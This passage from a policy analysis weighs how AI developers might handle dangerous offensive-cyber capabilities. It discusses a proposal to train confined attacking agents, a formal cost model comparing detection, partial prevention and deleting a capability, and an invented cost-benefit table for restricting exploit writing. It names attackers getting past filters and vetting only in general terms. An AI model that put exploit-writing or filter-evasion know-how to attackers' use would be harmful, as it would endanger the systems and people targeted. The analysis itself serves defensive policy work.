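The objection that restricted access hurts legitimate users is harder to answer for small organizations, which often lack the staff to use such a model safely. One proposal is for a few trusted operators to keep control of the model and test other organizations' systems as a service. A hospital could then learn its weaknesses without running or protecting the model itself. However, the operators would hold a list of unrepaired flaws at many hospitals, which attackers would have a strong reason to steal.

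Zhuo, Ding and colleagues went further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026), arguing that defenders should train attacking agents themselves. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, but agents can attack thousands of neglected systems and profit even if most attempts fail. Neither safeguards nor filtered training data would stop someone who controls an open model.

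Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need their own offensive agents to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. They would confine these agents to monitored test networks and use the results to train other agents that only defend.

This plan's weakness is its reliance on restricted access, which Zhuo and colleagues say stops working once a capability is widely available. They could answer that confinement only has to last until others develop similar agents, but until then a stolen agent would give attackers a capability they lacked. It is also unclear whether an agent can be purely defensive, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

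The paper allowed that agents might not routinely discover unknown flaws, but two months later Mythos Preview had found thousands. This supports the warning about cheap attacks but weakens the case for training a separate attacker, since defenders can use a general model that already has the skill.

### Deleting once or keeping up

Restricted access needs continual work, because attackers look for new ways to deceive the reviewers or get past the filters. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, give a formal model of the difference between such upkeep and deleting a dangerous capability once. Its main variables are:

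- a, the attacker's capability, which starts at a₀ and grows at rate g;
- χ, which is 1 if the defender has deleted the dangerous action and 0 otherwise;
- P, the amount of partial prevention, such as hardened systems and closed openings;
- θ, the strength with which partial prevention reduces the danger;
- Λ₀, the danger per unit of attacker capability when there is no prevention.

The rate at which irreversible catastrophes occur is

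Λ = (1 − χ) × Λ₀ × a × e^(−θP).

Deletion makes this zero however capable the attacker becomes. Partial prevention only shrinks it, so a sufficiently capable attacker overcomes any fixed P. The defender adds π to the prevention each year, and each unit of the attacker's capability opens ξ new gaps:

dP/dt = π − ξa.

Detection must also keep up with the attacker. Let c be the detection needed per unit of attacker capability, let each κ be a price, and let r be the discount rate, the rate at which future costs count for less than present ones. If r is greater than g, the total costs over all future years are

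detection: κ_D × c × a₀ / (r − g)

partial prevention: κ_P × [g/(θr) + ξa₀/(r − g)]

deletion: κ_χ.

The second formula leaves out the cost of reaching the desired level of safety in the first place. The table combines values from Nagaraj and Lee's separate illustrations, with a discount rate of 10%. The units are arbitrary:

| Attacker's growth rate | Detection | Partial prevention, no new gaps (ξ = 0) | Partial prevention, new gaps (ξ = 0.5) | Deletion |
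|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 2 |
| 9% | 50 | 0.45 | 25.45 | 2 |

As the attacker's growth rate approaches the discount rate, detection becomes unaffordable, while the cost of removing the capability stays the same. Partial prevention stays cheap only if attackers don't find new gaps as they improve. They probably do find new gaps in vetting and filters.

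If prevention also slows the growth of the attacker's capability, the contest has a balance point at a = π/ξ, and the danger either dies away or grows without limit depending on where the contest starts. If attackers choose how much to invest, prevention that halves the danger per unit of capability cuts the expected harm to a quarter, because attackers also invest half as much.

The assumptions favor deletion more than they should because the formulas hold the price of detection fixed. If attacker capability doubled every year, g would be about 69%, far above any ordinary discount rate, and the formulas would give an infinite cost for detection. But if the price of detection fell at rate h because defenders use AI too, the denominator would be r + h − g, and with h equal to g, detection would cost 5 in every row of the table. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that they leave out the defender's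 growing capability.

They also assume that attackers improve more slowly when they have fewer targets. But AI companies mostly improve their models for ordinary customers, so attackers' tools get better whatever defenders do. In that case, any fixed yearly amount of prevention eventually falls behind, and the danger can no longer die away.

The most serious omission for legitimate users is that deletion costs only a single payment. If it also destroys useful work worth v a year, its total cost is

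κ_χ + v/r.

With v = 1, deletion costs 12 instead of 2, which is more than detection costs at 5% growth. The benefits being compared also differ, as Nagaraj and Lee say, because in their model detection limits reversible harm and only prevention affects irreversible harm. In practice, detection can sometimes affect both kinds of harm, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment during a waiting period.

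The argument for deletion is strongest when a company deletes something from its own systems, such as a password that nobody needs, because the company loses almost nothing and an attacker can't get the same access elsewhere. The argument is weaker when a developer deletes a skill from its model, because this also removes many legitimate uses, and attackers may find the skill in another model.

### A choice for one capability

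Suppose a developer has to decide what to do about a model's ability to write working exploits. It can let everyone use the ability behind a filter, restrict it to vetted users, or remove it. Let V be the yearly value to legitimate users, H the yearly harm if attackers could use the ability freely, and s the share of that harm that they could cause with other models anyway. If an option keeps a share k of the value and blocks a share b of the misuse, its net benefit is

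kV − (1 − b)(1 − s)H.

In this invented example, V is $300 million. The filter keeps 80% of the value and blocks 60% of the misuse, restriction keeps 50% and blocks 95%, and removal keeps nothing and blocks everything. The first column shows (1 − s)H, the harm that this model would add without safeguards:

| Added harm | Filter for everyone | Vetted users only | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $160 million | $140 million | 0 |
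| $1 billion | −$160 million | $100 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | −$3.76 billion | −$350 million | 0 |

The filter is best if the added harm is below about $257 million, and removal is best above $3 billion. Between these amounts, restriction is best.

The better choice can change as substitutes appear. If H is $1 billion and no other model can write such exploits, the developer should restrict the ability. If a public model later lets attackers cause 80% of the harm anyway, the added harm falls to $200 million, and the filter becomes the slightly better choice.

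For exploit writing, a figure of zero makes removal look better than it is, because removing the skill would also make the model worse at programming. If that damage cost $200 million a year, restricting access would remain the better choice until the added harm reached $7 billion.

Reversibility matters most when the developer doesn't know which row of the table applies. Starting with restriction costs $20 million a year if the added harm is $200 million, and saves $260 million if it is $1 billion. The developer should therefore start with restriction unless it is more than 93% sure that the lower figure is right. It can loosen the restriction later, whereas tightening a filter doesn't undo attacks that have already happened. If some of those attacks would do permanent damage, the developer should want even more certainty before opening access. If it published the weights, it could never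 return to restriction, even if its estimate was wrong.
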